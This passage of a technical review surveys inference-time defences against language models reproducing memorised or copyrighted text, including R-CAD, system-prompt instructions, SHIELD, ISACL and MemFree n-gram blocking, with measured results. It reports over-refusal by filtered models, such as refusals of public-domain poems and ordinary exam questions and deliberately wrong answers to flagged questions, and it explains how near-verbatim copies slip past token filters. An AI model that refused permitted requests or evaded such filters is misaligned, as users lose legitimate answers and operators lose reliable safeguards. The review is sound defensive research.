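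When leaks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate means that most substitutions replace harmless answers. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 would elicit a protected sample and the lookup wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million prompts, at most 100 substitutions would prevent a leak and about 10,000 would replace a harmless answer. The quality of the substitutes therefore matters mainly to users whose original answers were harmless.

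### Lowering the probability of the protected passage

A less drastic response to a match is to let the model write its own answer but steer it away from the passage that the lookup found. Reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD) does this. Context-aware decoding makes a model rely more heavily on a document in its prompt so that it invents less. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) reversed the method in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* for copyrighted text that owners want a model to stop reproducing.

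R-CAD first computes an embedding of the prompt and retrieves the closest passage, c, from the protected list. It then runs the model twice for every token of the answer, once as usual and once with c in the model's input. The second run shows which tokens the passage makes more likely. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. R-CAD combines the two sets of logits:

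new score(y) = (1 + α) × logit(y) − α × logit(y | c).

The variable y is a candidate for the next token, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. To get probabilities, the software exponentiates the new scores and divides each result by the total. In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is p(y)^(1+α) / p(y | c)^α. This lowers the weight of tokens that the passage makes more likely and raises the weight of tokens that it makes less likely.

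The table below gives three invented cases. In the first, the model has partly memorised a protected sentence. It gives the correct next word a probability of 90% on its own and 99% with the passage in its context, while two other words fall from 8% and 2% to 0.8% and 0.2%. In the second, the model has fully memorised the sentence, so adding the passage doesn't change the probabilities. The third is a factual question, such as how old Steve Jobs was when he died. The model gives the right age a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, and adding a protected news article changes these to 98% and 2%.

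| Strength α | Next word, half-remembered | Next word, known by heart | Correct age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 90% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 99% | 34% |
| 1 | 45% | 99% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 99% | 0.03% |

The middle column shows that R-CAD has the least effect on the text the model has memorised best, because it subtracts only what the passage adds. In practice, seeing a passage usually makes a model at least slightly more certain of the next word, and the formula can amplify a slight change, so the real effect probably lies between the first two columns. But R-CAD does not guarantee that it will stop the model from reproducing a passage in full.

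The last column shows why R-CAD harms answers. The formula can't distinguish a protected sentence from the facts in it, so it pushes the model away from both. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so an owner who wants an article withheld usually has no claim on details such as the age of the person in it.

Wei and colleagues measured this harm on a Llama 2 7B model trained on news articles until it memorised them. They asked it factual questions about the protected articles and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 40.5 without any defence. When R-CAD had the right article for every question, the score fell to 14.9 at α = 1, 8.3 at α = 2 and 5.7 at α = 3. They used α = 3 for their main results because it reduced copying most.

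Those main results nevertheless show no loss, with an F1 score of 40.5 with and without R-CAD. Wei and colleagues apply R-CAD only if the distance between the prompt and the closest passage, as measured by the search library Faiss, is at most 0.15. If this is the library's usual squared distance between vectors of length 1, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.925. A short question about an article is rarely that close to the full text, so the system answered the test questions as if it had no defence. A prompt that quotes the article's opening is much closer and does trigger R-CAD.

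This is a sensible way to set a threshold, because it separates requests to continue a text from questions about it. But some legitimate questions look like requests to continue a text, for example when someone pastes in several paragraphs of an article and asks what happened next. R-CAD would then push the model's answer away from the facts. As with *DPF-CM*, the quality score looks unharmed mainly because the test rarely triggered the defence.

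*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which R-CAD also damaged spelling. It sometimes ran words together, as in "windsstrengthened", or produced words that don't exist. The formula explains this too, because once it has made every token that fits the protected sentence less likely, including the one that begins with a space, the most likely remaining token may not fit at all. The answers also became less relevant to the prompt, and they still contained long copied passages, the longest 291 characters.

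A smaller α does less damage, and *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tests R-CAD with α from 0.1 to 1.0. In the invented example, however, the copied word still has a probability of 45% even when α is 1. Any α above zero also needs the second run of the model, which cut the speed to 53% of normal in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

R-CAD needs the model's logits, so an operator who rents a model through a service that returns only text can't use it. The operator can still substitute answers by computing prompt embeddings with a separate model, storing the prepared answers as text, and looking up each prompt before deciding whether to call the rented model.

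## Screening prompts and redirecting them before the model answers

A lookup in a vector database detects prompts that resemble a stored passage. An operator can also screen prompts by their subject or by what they ask for, and then refuse, add a warning or steer the model towards another answer. Such a screen can cover an entire author or topic without an entry for every passage, but it may also flag prompts from people who only want to discuss that author or topic.

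### Standing instructions

The simplest measure is a standing instruction, a line of text that the operator places before every conversation. Wei and colleagues tested several in their comparison of copyright defences. They wrote some themselves, including a polite request not to generate copyrighted content, and took others from deployed products. One of the latter is an order to decline requests for news articles, song lyrics and published books. Another is a statement that the model was not trained on copyrighted books, whether or not that is true.

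A standing instruction adds almost no overhead and needs no list of protected text, but it cannot guarantee that the model will not copy, because the model has to recognise protected text while writing it. Aerni and colleagues tried an instruction to be original, but some long copies remained. Researchers now use such instructions mainly as a baseline for other defences, as in *Anchored Decoding*.

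If a policy only states a prohibition, the model decides how to reply. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) prints a fuller policy, under which the model refuses to copy more than a fair-use excerpt (the limited quotation that US law permits). It offers a summary where possible, or directs the user to public sources and gives a citation. Under this policy, a reader who asks what happens in a novel should get an ordinary answer, and one who asks for the first chapter should get a summary.

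A blanket ban on copying also blocks harmless quotations, such as Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a way to make the ban switchable by training a model on pairs of passages, each an original and its paraphrase. Training rewards the paraphrase when the system prompt discourages copying, and the original otherwise. An operator can then turn quotation off for a creative-writing tool and leave it on for a reference tool. Because the method changes the model's weights, it isn't purely an inference-time defence.

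An early, narrower proposal was for software to detect when a user asks for a quotation and return a canned reply. It came out of an experiment in which a chatbot answered half a million machine-written questions, but the results suggest that it would have prevented few leaks. Of the 1,709 replies that repeated thirteen consecutive words of training text, only 106 answered a request for a quotation. The software would also block harmless requests, such as for a line of Shakespeare.

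### Filters that classify the question or the answer

A filter is a classifier, separate from the model that writes the answer, that checks the question or the finished answer. The operator then acts on the result. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared such filters and standing instructions with fine-tuning, which was then the usual way to make a model forget something. The three existing benchmarks it used test whether a model stops answering questions about a subject, which is a stricter goal than preventing copying. For example, a model that discussed Harry Potter freely without quoting a line would fail.

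The first benchmark has 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Thaker and colleagues instructed several models to answer as if they had never known the series. This halved Llama 2 7B's score, but a short round of fine-tuning reduced it more. With the instruction, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the briefly fine-tuned 7B model. GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama 2 model, including the fine-tuned ones, largely because it refused to discuss the books.

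The instruction also worsened answers to some unrelated questions. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks one of four endings to a story, Llama 2 7B fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 55.7%. On two of the other three tests, the instruction made almost no difference. Thaker and colleagues suspect that small models are very sensitive to how a question is presented, so an operator should test a standing instruction on ordinary tasks as well as on protected text.

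The second benchmark, TOFU, has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The task is to suppress everything about 2, 10 or 20 of them. The standing instruction did not change the answers, so Thaker and colleagues put a filter after the model and tried four versions.

| Filter on the answer | Withheld, 2 protected authors | Withheld, 20 protected authors | Other authors answered correctly, 2 protected | Other authors answered correctly, 20 protected |
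|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the protected names | 95.0% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, given the protected names | 82.5% | 92.5% | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Keyword search for the names | 100% | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |

The plain Llama 2 7B filter withheld most of the answers it should have let through when it had 20 names to check. Training a small classifier on top of the same model fixed this, and the operator could run it without sending private data to an outside company. The keyword search worked well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Real questions often identify people indirectly, with phrases like "her second novel" or "the man who lived next door", so filtering is harder in practice than on this benchmark.

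A user who triggers one of these filters gets a fixed refusal, even if the question is harmless. That may be right when the question is about a private person who has asked a company to stop processing their data, but it is excessive when the question is about a novelist whose publisher objects only to copying.

The third benchmark, WMDP, tests expert knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It doesn't measure recitation of training text, but it shows how filtering questions affects accuracy. Thaker and colleagues had Llama 2 7B judge whether each biology or computing question was suitable for a general college exam. If it wasn't, they instructed the answering model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the dangerous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for the best fine-tuning method. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.1% to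 56.6%. The drawback is that a biology student whose question was too advanced would get a wrong answer without warning.

Thaker and colleagues assumed that users would ask about the forgotten subject but would not try to get around the guard. They presented their filters as a baseline that more compute-intensive methods should beat. They noted that fine-tuned models were more likely to invent facts about the forgotten subject, while the guards more reliably produced a refusal.

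### What later tests found

The filters that need the least compute did much worse when other researchers tested them. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, adapted the method of asking a model whether a question falls within a forbidden subject. With Llama 3 8B as the filter, it caught 50% to 68% of the TOFU questions it should have refused, and with Llama 2 7B it caught 18% to 23%. On the weapons benchmark, the filters caught 33% to 76%, depending on the subject and the model, and also refused 14.5% or 28.4% of ordinary exam questions. These results are not directly comparable with those of the original TOFU filters, which checked answers rather than questions, but error rates this high would make a filter of little use.

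The trained classifier held up better in English, catching every protected TOFU question as originally worded and at least 92% of paraphrased ones. When Pan and Wang translated the questions, it caught 49% to 80% in French, 12% to 33% in Portuguese and 11% to 20% in Russian. A filter trained on English examples therefore protects mainly against English prompts.

Pan and Wang's own method replaces the classifier with written rules. It sorts the protected questions into clusters by their embeddings, and a language model writes one refusal rule for each cluster. The operator can then delete the protected questions and keep only the rules and cluster centres. When a question arrives, the software measures its distance from the nearest centres. Most questions are far away and go straight to the answering model. For the rest, a language model reads the rules for the nearby clusters and decides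 whether one applies.

As a separate filter, this method refused at least 92% of the protected questions, including those in French, Portuguese and Russian, and about 3% of ordinary exam questions. A version that screens and answers in a single step refused only 89% of the weapons benchmark's cybersecurity questions with one of the models. The distance check reduces screening time, which averaged 45 milliseconds for an ordinary exam question, compared with 139 when the model processed the rules every time. Because the rules describe subjects, the method also refuses legitimate questions about a protected author.

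Some systems use a classifier to flag certain prompts, then change how the model answers them. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes one that garbles the numbers representing a flagged prompt, so that the model answers a damaged version of the question. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrieves the protected answer closest to a flagged question, picks out its key phrases and blocks them as the model writes. The user gets a fluent reply without the crucial details.

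Deng and colleagues tested their system on a model trained on BBC news articles. Its score for reciting the articles fell from 58.4 to 4.3 out of 100, and its score on factual questions about them fell from 63.9 to 4.9. A model never trained on the articles scored 33.1 on the same questions. A standing instruction left the factual score at 47.9. The lost facts count as a success on this benchmark, where the goal is forgetting, but they are a loss for an operator who only wants to stop copying.

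An operator can also use a ready-made safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels text as safe or unsafe in a range of categories. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of three such classifiers on 257,210 sentences that had passed a set of training-data filters. Each classifier flagged between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of them. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 68.6% of Llama Guard's flags. Some of these flags may be correct, because the training-data filters target other things, such as hate speech. But a general classifier has no list of what a particular model has memorised, so it can detect only whether a sentence resembles protected material.

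### SHIELD: detect the work, check its status, guide the reply

SHIELD (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tries to distinguish requests for a copyrighted text from questions about it. Its three parts work with any model, including a rented one.

The first part is a detector. For each protected work c, Liu and colleagues train an n-gram language model, a simple model that predicts each token from the few before it. Theirs uses runs of ten tokens, so the probability of a text T is

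P(T | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | w₁, c) × …,

where each token wᵢ depends on at most the nine before it. In a single book, most runs of nine tokens occur only once, so the next token is usually either certain or impossible. The detector therefore works much like exact matching. It reacts to five consecutive ten-token matches, which amounts to 14 matching tokens in a row. It also looks for the title and author, so a request for "the first page" of a named novel can trigger it without quoting anything.

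The second part checks whether the work is still under copyright. It first searches Project Gutenberg and treats any title it finds there as free to use. For other titles it queries Perplexity, a search service that runs on a language model, and stores the result for later requests. This lets an operator correct a work's status without retraining anything. But a wrong status either switches the guard off for a protected book or blocks a free one. The status can vary by country, so Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting for the user's location, but they did not build this.

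If the work is protected, the third part guides the reply by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The examples, all about Harry Potter, show the model refusing to reproduce the text but answering questions about the book, such as who wrote it or what happens in it. A user who asks for the text gets a short refusal with a copyright warning. If the work is not protected, the model answers as usual.

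Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the openings of 50 copyrighted bestsellers. They either asked for the text by title or supplied its first fifty words. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Refusals without SHIELD | Refusals with SHIELD | Longest copied run without | Longest copied run with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 100% | 119 words | 6 words |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 100% | 33 words | 8 words |
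| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 92% | 65 words | 3 words |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 98 words | 3 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 79% | 22 words | 5 words |

A match of three to eight words can easily be chance, so copying of these books had practically stopped. Protection was less complete for song lyrics. With SHIELD, Llama 2 refused 94.5% of requests for the lyrics of 100 popular songs, but its longest copied run fell only from 51 words to 45. The tests also favoured the detector, because its database contained the works that Liu and colleagues asked for, and SHIELD doesn't react to a book that is missing from the database.

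When SHIELD checked only the prompt and found a protected work, Llama 3 replied in 43% of the usual time, because a refusal of about 22 words replaced an answer of about 114. When SHIELD checked the answer as well, the model had to write two replies, and a triggered request took 157% of the usual time. Requests that didn't trigger it took at most 1% longer. These timings leave out the web search, which Liu and colleagues expect an operator to run in the background, storing the results. The first person to ask about a new title would therefore either wait for the search or get an answer before the check had finished.

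The evidence on legitimate requests is weaker. Liu and colleagues ran SHIELD on public-domain books and poems and found identical scores with and without it. But the detector's database held only copyrighted works, so it found no matches and the guard never switched on. The experiment didn't test the copyright check either, which matters only when the detector finds a work that turns out to be free of copyright.

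Another experiment shows how much SHIELD depends on those first two parts. With the guiding examples added to every request, the models refused 64% to 100% of requests for public-domain books, so a wrong detection usually leads to a wrong refusal. SHIELD also cannot make a cautious model less cautious. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests for famous public-domain poems with or without it.

The examples tell the model to answer ordinary questions about a protected book, which is the right design for copyright. But Liu and colleagues tested only requests for the text itself, so an operator should test how often the model refuses a student who names a protected novel and asks about its themes.

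### Predicting a leak from the model's internal state

All these screens judge the words of a request. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, instead try to predict from the model's internal computation whether it is about to recite training data. After the model has processed the whole prompt, but before it starts to write, ISACL averages the numbers in the model's last layer over all the prompt's tokens. It passes the result to a small neural network trained to recognise prompts that lead to copying.

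Zhang and colleagues built the network's training data from excerpts of 16 novels, to which they added works by J.K. Rowling. They had the model continue each excerpt and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real next sentences. They labelled the highest-scoring excerpts as leaks and an equal share of the lowest-scoring ones as safe, and discarded the rest. They tried shares of 10%, 20% and 30% at each end.

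| Model | Top and bottom 10% | Top and bottom 20% | Top and bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.8% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 91.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The percentages show how often ISACL put an excerpt in the right group, where guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy falls as less clear cases are included, and a real service has to judge every prompt, including the two-fifths that even the hardest test left out. Asking the same models whether a continuation would leak gave results between 50% and 65%, so the internal state carries useful information. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), probes on two much smaller models similarly ranked a memorised sequence above one that wasn't memorised 78% to 93% of the time.

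Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the network an embedding of the true next passage, retrieved from a database. This raised accuracy on the hardest split from 73.7% to 77.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The database contained every test excerpt paired with its continuation, so the search always found the right one. The gain would be smaller for prompts that aren't in the database.

The test may also overstate ISACL's performance. Zhang and colleagues split the excerpts at random, so passages from the same novel probably appeared in both training and testing. The network could then have learned partly to recognise the novels that the model recites well. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the request. For the 70B model on the hardest split, it was 85.2%, 67.6% and 62.5% with three different instructions for producing the continuations.

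ISACL's rates of missed leaks and false alarms also shifted from one random split to another, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Because leaks are rare, most of the answers it stopped would be harmless, as with the vector lookup. With one leak per thousand prompts and an 8% error rate in both directions, ISACL would stop nearly ninety harmless answers for every leak it prevented.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on books published in 2025, after its training data ends. The model's continuations had an average ROUGE-L of only 0.11 with the real text, and none scored above 0.20, so there was nothing to detect. These books would have been a good test of false alarms, but they reported only the similarity scores, not how many of the passages ISACL would have flagged.

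For Llama 3.1 70B, the prediction took 0.13 seconds, while writing a continuation and checking it against the original took 1.68 seconds. Little of the 0.13 seconds is extra time for a harmless prompt, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. But the operator needs access to the model's internal numbers, which rented models don't usually provide.

Zhang and colleagues built only the detector, leaving the operator to decide whether to stop the model before it writes anything or alter the output. In principle, ISACL treats legitimate questions better than a filter by subject, since a question about a novel's plot shouldn't put the model in the same state as the novel's opening lines. But the literal-copying tests used only continuations of fiction, so ISACL's behaviour on such questions is unknown. An operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by using ISACL only to decide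 which answers to check against the protected list.

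## Blocking copied text while it is being generated

To catch leaks that follow an innocent prompt, software has to compare the model's output with the protected list. It can check the finished answer and regenerate it if it finds a match, or check each token before the model writes it.

### Rejecting an answer and trying again

The simplest response to a match is to discard the answer and run the model again, with a new random draw, until an answer passes. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. It doesn't distort the model's writing, because accepted answers follow the model's own probabilities, restricted to acceptable answers (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). If the model would normally give one acceptable answer three times as often as another, it still does.

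Regenerating an answer until it contains no protected text can take any number of attempts. If a share q of the model's answers to a prompt contain protected text, the model needs 1 / (1 − q) attempts on average. That is 1.1 attempts when one answer in ten leaks, but 100 when 99 in a hundred do. Under greedy decoding every attempt gives the same answer, so trying again never helps.

Generating the output again is also wasteful, because one copied sentence can cause a whole page of good text to be discarded. Ippolito and colleagues note that a filter that blocks an answer only if the complete output appears in the training text will miss one that opens with a copied passage and continues with new text.

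### Memorisation-free decoding

The filter that Ippolito and colleagues built, which they call memorisation-free decoding or MemFree, rejects single tokens instead of whole answers. For each new token it works as follows:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software takes the last n − 1 tokens of the text so far, including the prompt, and adds the highest-scoring candidate to make a run of n tokens.
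3. It looks up this run in a Bloom filter that holds the protected n-grams.
4. If the run is there, the software sets the candidate's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and tests the next candidate in the same way.
5. The model writes the first candidate that passes, and the cycle starts again.

Written as a rule for each candidate t,

new score(t) = −∞ if the last n − 1 tokens followed by t are on the list, and score(t) otherwise.

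The software only has to check the run that ends in the new token, because it checked earlier runs as the model generated them. Sampling requires a few more lookups, because every token on the shortlist has to pass. The software removes forbidden tokens before it makes the shortlist, so a shortlist of forty still holds forty allowed tokens.

Suppose the protected list contains this sentence from an invented novel: "The harbour master locked the gate at nine and threw the key into the water." Suppose also that each word is one token and n is 5. The model has memorised the sentence, and the prompt ends with "The harbour master". At each step, the model assigns the highest probability to the next word of the original.

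| First choice | Run of five words it would complete | On the list? | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | None yet (only four words) | – | locked |
| the | The harbour master locked the | Yes | his |
| gate | harbour master locked his gate | No | gate |
| at | master locked his gate at | No | at |
| nine | locked his gate at nine | No | nine |
| and | his gate at nine and | No | and |
| threw | gate at nine and threw | Yes | tossed |
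| the | at nine and tossed the | No | the |
| key | nine and tossed the key | No | key |
| into | and tossed the key into | No | into |
| the | tossed the key into the | No | the |
| water | the key into the water | Yes | sea |

The result is "The harbour master locked his gate at nine and tossed the key into the sea." The filter's guarantee holds, since no five consecutive words come from the original. But twelve of the fifteen words remain in their original order, and any reader would call the sentence a copy. After each forced change, the model can copy the next four words, because no run containing the new word is on the list.

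### The 2022 experiment

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, small by today's standards. The researchers could search its training data, the Pile. They used their 1.6-gigabyte filter, which holds only the ten-token runs that occur at least ten times.

The test used 30,000 passages from the Pile, some appearing there once or twice and others more than a hundred times. Each model received the first fifty tokens of a passage and wrote the next fifty with greedy decoding. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages exactly without a filter and four with MemFree. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not on the list.

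The researchers also compared the models' continuations with the real ones using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. Without the filter, the average score rose clearly with model size, but with it the average stayed at about 0.6 for every size. The score fell most for the passages with the most copies and barely changed for continuations that hadn't resembled the original. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the continuation noticeably more similar to the original. It worked slightly less well on Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile.

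### How near-copies get through

A score of 0.6 is high for text that should be new. A model can reach it because it has to change only one token in every n to pass the filter, as the harbour master's sentence shows. The table below applies this to a memorised passage of fifty tokens whose opening is in the prompt, assuming that the model returns to the original wording after each forced change.

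| Run length n | Forced changes | Tokens still copied | BLEU score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 66% | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 80% | 0.46 |
| 7 | 8 | 84% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 3 | 94% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1 | 98% | 0.98 |

Ippolito and colleagues use n = 10. At that setting, a passage with the fewest possible changes scores 0.76, just above their threshold of 0.75 for memorised text, so their filter can work perfectly and still let through text that they would count as memorised. The average of 0.6 is lower, presumably because it also includes passages that the model had not memorised well and others where its output diverged from the original after the first change.

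Models tend to return to the memorised passage after one forced change, because the text so far still matches it almost exactly and the passage's next word is usually the most likely again. The researchers' examples include "Wildlife" turning into "Wildife", "claim" into "claims" and "Quarter" into "quarter". In one story the filter rejected "said" and then "replied", and the model wrote "answered". Most of a random sample of outputs that stayed nearly identical were repetitive text or lists of numbers.

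Some evasions leave the visible text unchanged. A model can often spell the same word with different tokens, and a filter that compares tokens treats the two spellings as different text.

Changing one token may not protect personal data. In one output, the filter forced the model to alter the start of an email link, but the model then wrote out the address. An address or phone number is often shorter than ten tokens, so a ten-token filter stops it only when the surrounding words also match. To protect such values, an operator has to list each one separately, in every format the model might use.

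Models often produce near-copies even without a filter that blocks exact ones. The 2022 tests found up to twice as many approximate copies as exact ones, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a wider gap in OLMo 2 32B. They gave the model fifty tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the next fifty tokens exactly for 0.61% of the passages. Allowing up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements raised the figure to 1.62%.

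The researchers then estimated how likely the model is, when sampling, to produce a near-copy, meaning text within five edits of the original. Their method keeps the twenty most likely partial continuations at every step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are near-copies. The sum is a lower bound because the search drops some near-copies. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the older Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of producing a near-copy.

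The gap between near-exact and exact copying was much larger in bigger models. Cooper and colleagues counted the passages of *Gatsby* that Llama 2 had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of nearly copying but a smaller chance of copying exactly. The 7B model had 76 such passages and the 70B model had 1,606. In 80% of the 1,606, the model could not produce the exact text because at least one token was not among the forty most likely, from which it chose. A typical difference was a space after a dash. These models ran without a filter, so the figures show what a filter against fifty-token copies would miss. A ten-token filter would catch many of these passages, since a text with one stray space contains long exact runs, but it would then push the model into making further small changes.

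Different editions of a book cause the same problem. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a nearly complete copy of the first Harry Potter novel generated with Llama 3.1 70B. The copy matched the reference text to 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. A list built from the British edition lacks every run that contains a differing American spelling, so each such word lets the model copy several more tokens without being blocked.

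Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial product. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped an exact copy of a well-known function but let through versions with renamed variables or different formatting. Copilot sometimes introduced such differences even when no one tried to provoke them, by changing capitals or spaces or making small mistakes.

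### What blocking does to harmless answers

If a Bloom filter raises a false alarm in 0.1% of lookups and the software checks each of the 500 tokens in an answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

So the guard changes at least one token in about two out of five harmless answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate in the 2022 experiment, it changes a token in over 99% of them. To limit this to one harmless answer in a hundred, the rate has to fall to about one in 50,000. That takes about 22.5 bits per entry, or 2.8 gigabytes for a billion entries, which fits easily in the memory of a server that runs a large model.

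With whole-answer rejection, the same 0.1% rate would make the model rewrite 39% of harmless answers, for an average of about 1.65 attempts per answer. This would take much more computing time, but the user would see only answers that the model had written without constraint. MemFree avoids the extra computing time but damages the text.

Ippolito and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss of accuracy by searching the reference answers of standard tests for runs of text that the filter would block. A model under the filter could not give a reference answer that contained one.

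| Test | Reference answers with a blocked run | Share of all ten-token runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD 2.0) | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 0.5% | 10.6% |

The right-hand column helps to explain the middle one. The filter flagged 1% of runs by chance, so well over half of the blocks in the medical and news summaries were random errors, which a slightly larger filter would have removed. The long summaries suffered most because they contain many runs. Question-answering tests have few answers of ten tokens or more, but those few are often the names of people or institutions, so the matches are real. Summaries of bills have both problems, since they may have to give the official name of a law, such as the Employee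 Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, and a larger filter would not prevent those blocks. The figures overstate the harm where a model can word a good answer differently.

The effect of blocking a token depends on which token the model ranks next. In published examples, blocking produced "a force to be reckon with" and "at lest a source of niacin", and made the model write 304 before 303 in a numbered list. The numbering error is the most worrying, because when a digit is blocked, the next most likely token is often another digit, and a wrong dose or date is harder for a reader to notice than a misspelt word. Blocking can damage code just as easily. When a filter blocked "Activity" in an Android function call, the model wrote "startActivities" instead of "startActivity". Both functions exist, but they expect different inputs, so the program would not compile.

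These faults occur because the software acts one token at a time and can't look ahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three binary digits at random, and a rule requires exactly one 1, so the valid results are 001, 010 and 100. If the software discards invalid results after they are complete, each valid one comes out a third of the time. If it blocks digit by digit, the model still starts with 1 half the time, and the other two digits must then be 0. So 100 comes out half the time, and 010 and 001 a quarter each.

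Much the same happens with copied prose. Under a rule that blocks ten-token matches, the model starts copying a protected passage as often as before, and the software intervenes only at the tenth token. If the model has already written "the old man finally kicked the" and the software blocks "bucket", hardly any other word fits. A model that started the sentence again might simply write that the man died. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) warns that token-by-token constraints can lead a model into text so improbable that it can hardly recover, because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next.

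The filter can also cause problems when the user supplies the text. If someone pastes a paragraph from a protected article and asks for a spelling check, the model can't return the paragraph intact and has to introduce a change every ten tokens. An operator can avoid this by allowing any run of tokens that already appears in the prompt, since repeating it reveals nothing new to the user.

MemFree adds almost no computing time. *Anchored Decoding* measured no slowdown on a 70-billion-weight model. The user can read the answer as the model writes it, because each word is checked before it appears. Like R-CAD, MemFree needs access to the model's scores.

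### Refinements and later tests

The easiest improvement is to ignore differences in case, spacing and punctuation. The system in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* removes them before it compares texts, and it matches characters, so the way a model splits words into tokens doesn't affect the match. A token-by-token filter can also ignore these differences if the operator builds the index that way from the start. It would then catch "quarter" for "Quarter" and the stray space after a dash, but not "Wildife" or "answered".

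That system uses runs of 25 characters, about six tokens of English. Such short runs work because the system only uses them to find longer quotations, which another model then rewrites. A filter that blocked every protected run of 25 characters would block many names and ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues concede that even a filter on runs of ten tokens stops a model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

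Another option is to make a protected token less likely without forbidding it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Don't Repeat Yourself* for a different purpose, to stop a model from getting stuck repeating its own words. They report that standard remedies, including n-gram blocking, suppress such loops only at strengths that also damage formatting and fluency. Their method lowers a token's score only if the token would extend an exact repetition of an earlier passage, and it exempts formatting marks.

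A guard against copying could use both ideas, but it would lose its guarantee. If the model gives the next word of a memorised passage a probability of 99%, that word stays more likely than all the alternatives combined until the penalty exceeds the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. A penalty that large would effectively ban most ordinary words, because the model usually has several good alternatives to them.

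An operator could also combine the two methods in this section. When the software found a match, it would discard the last sentence and have the model write it again, and it would block single tokens only if several attempts failed. The model could then avoid a copied phrase from the start instead of being blocked partway through. This would cause a short delay, because the software would have to hold back each sentence until it was complete.

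The original method has done poorly in later tests. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, the researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on news articles and then applied MemFree to it. MemFree broke up the longest copies but left most of the copied text unchanged, because the filter does not remove the n − 1 tokens that the model has already written.

*Anchored Decoding* tested MemFree with run lengths from 3 to 10 on three much larger models, using passages from 16 copyrighted novels. It paired each model with each of two smaller models trained only on openly licensed text. The target was to close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the larger model and the smaller one. MemFree reached the target in one of the six pairings, with large losses in accuracy and fluency.

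The test may understate what a full index can do, because the list for each prompt held only the closest passage found by a search, and the model could copy from any other. A longer list would still leave the operator with the same trade-off in choosing n. At n = 10 the model can reproduce nine-tenths of a passage, while at n = 3 the filter has to alter every third word of it, as well as any harmless sentence that shares three consecutive words with the list.

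## Rewriting, redacting or withholding the finished answer

Unlike a token-by-token filter, software that waits for the whole answer can rewrite a copied sentence, mask a single detail such as a phone number, or withhold the answer.

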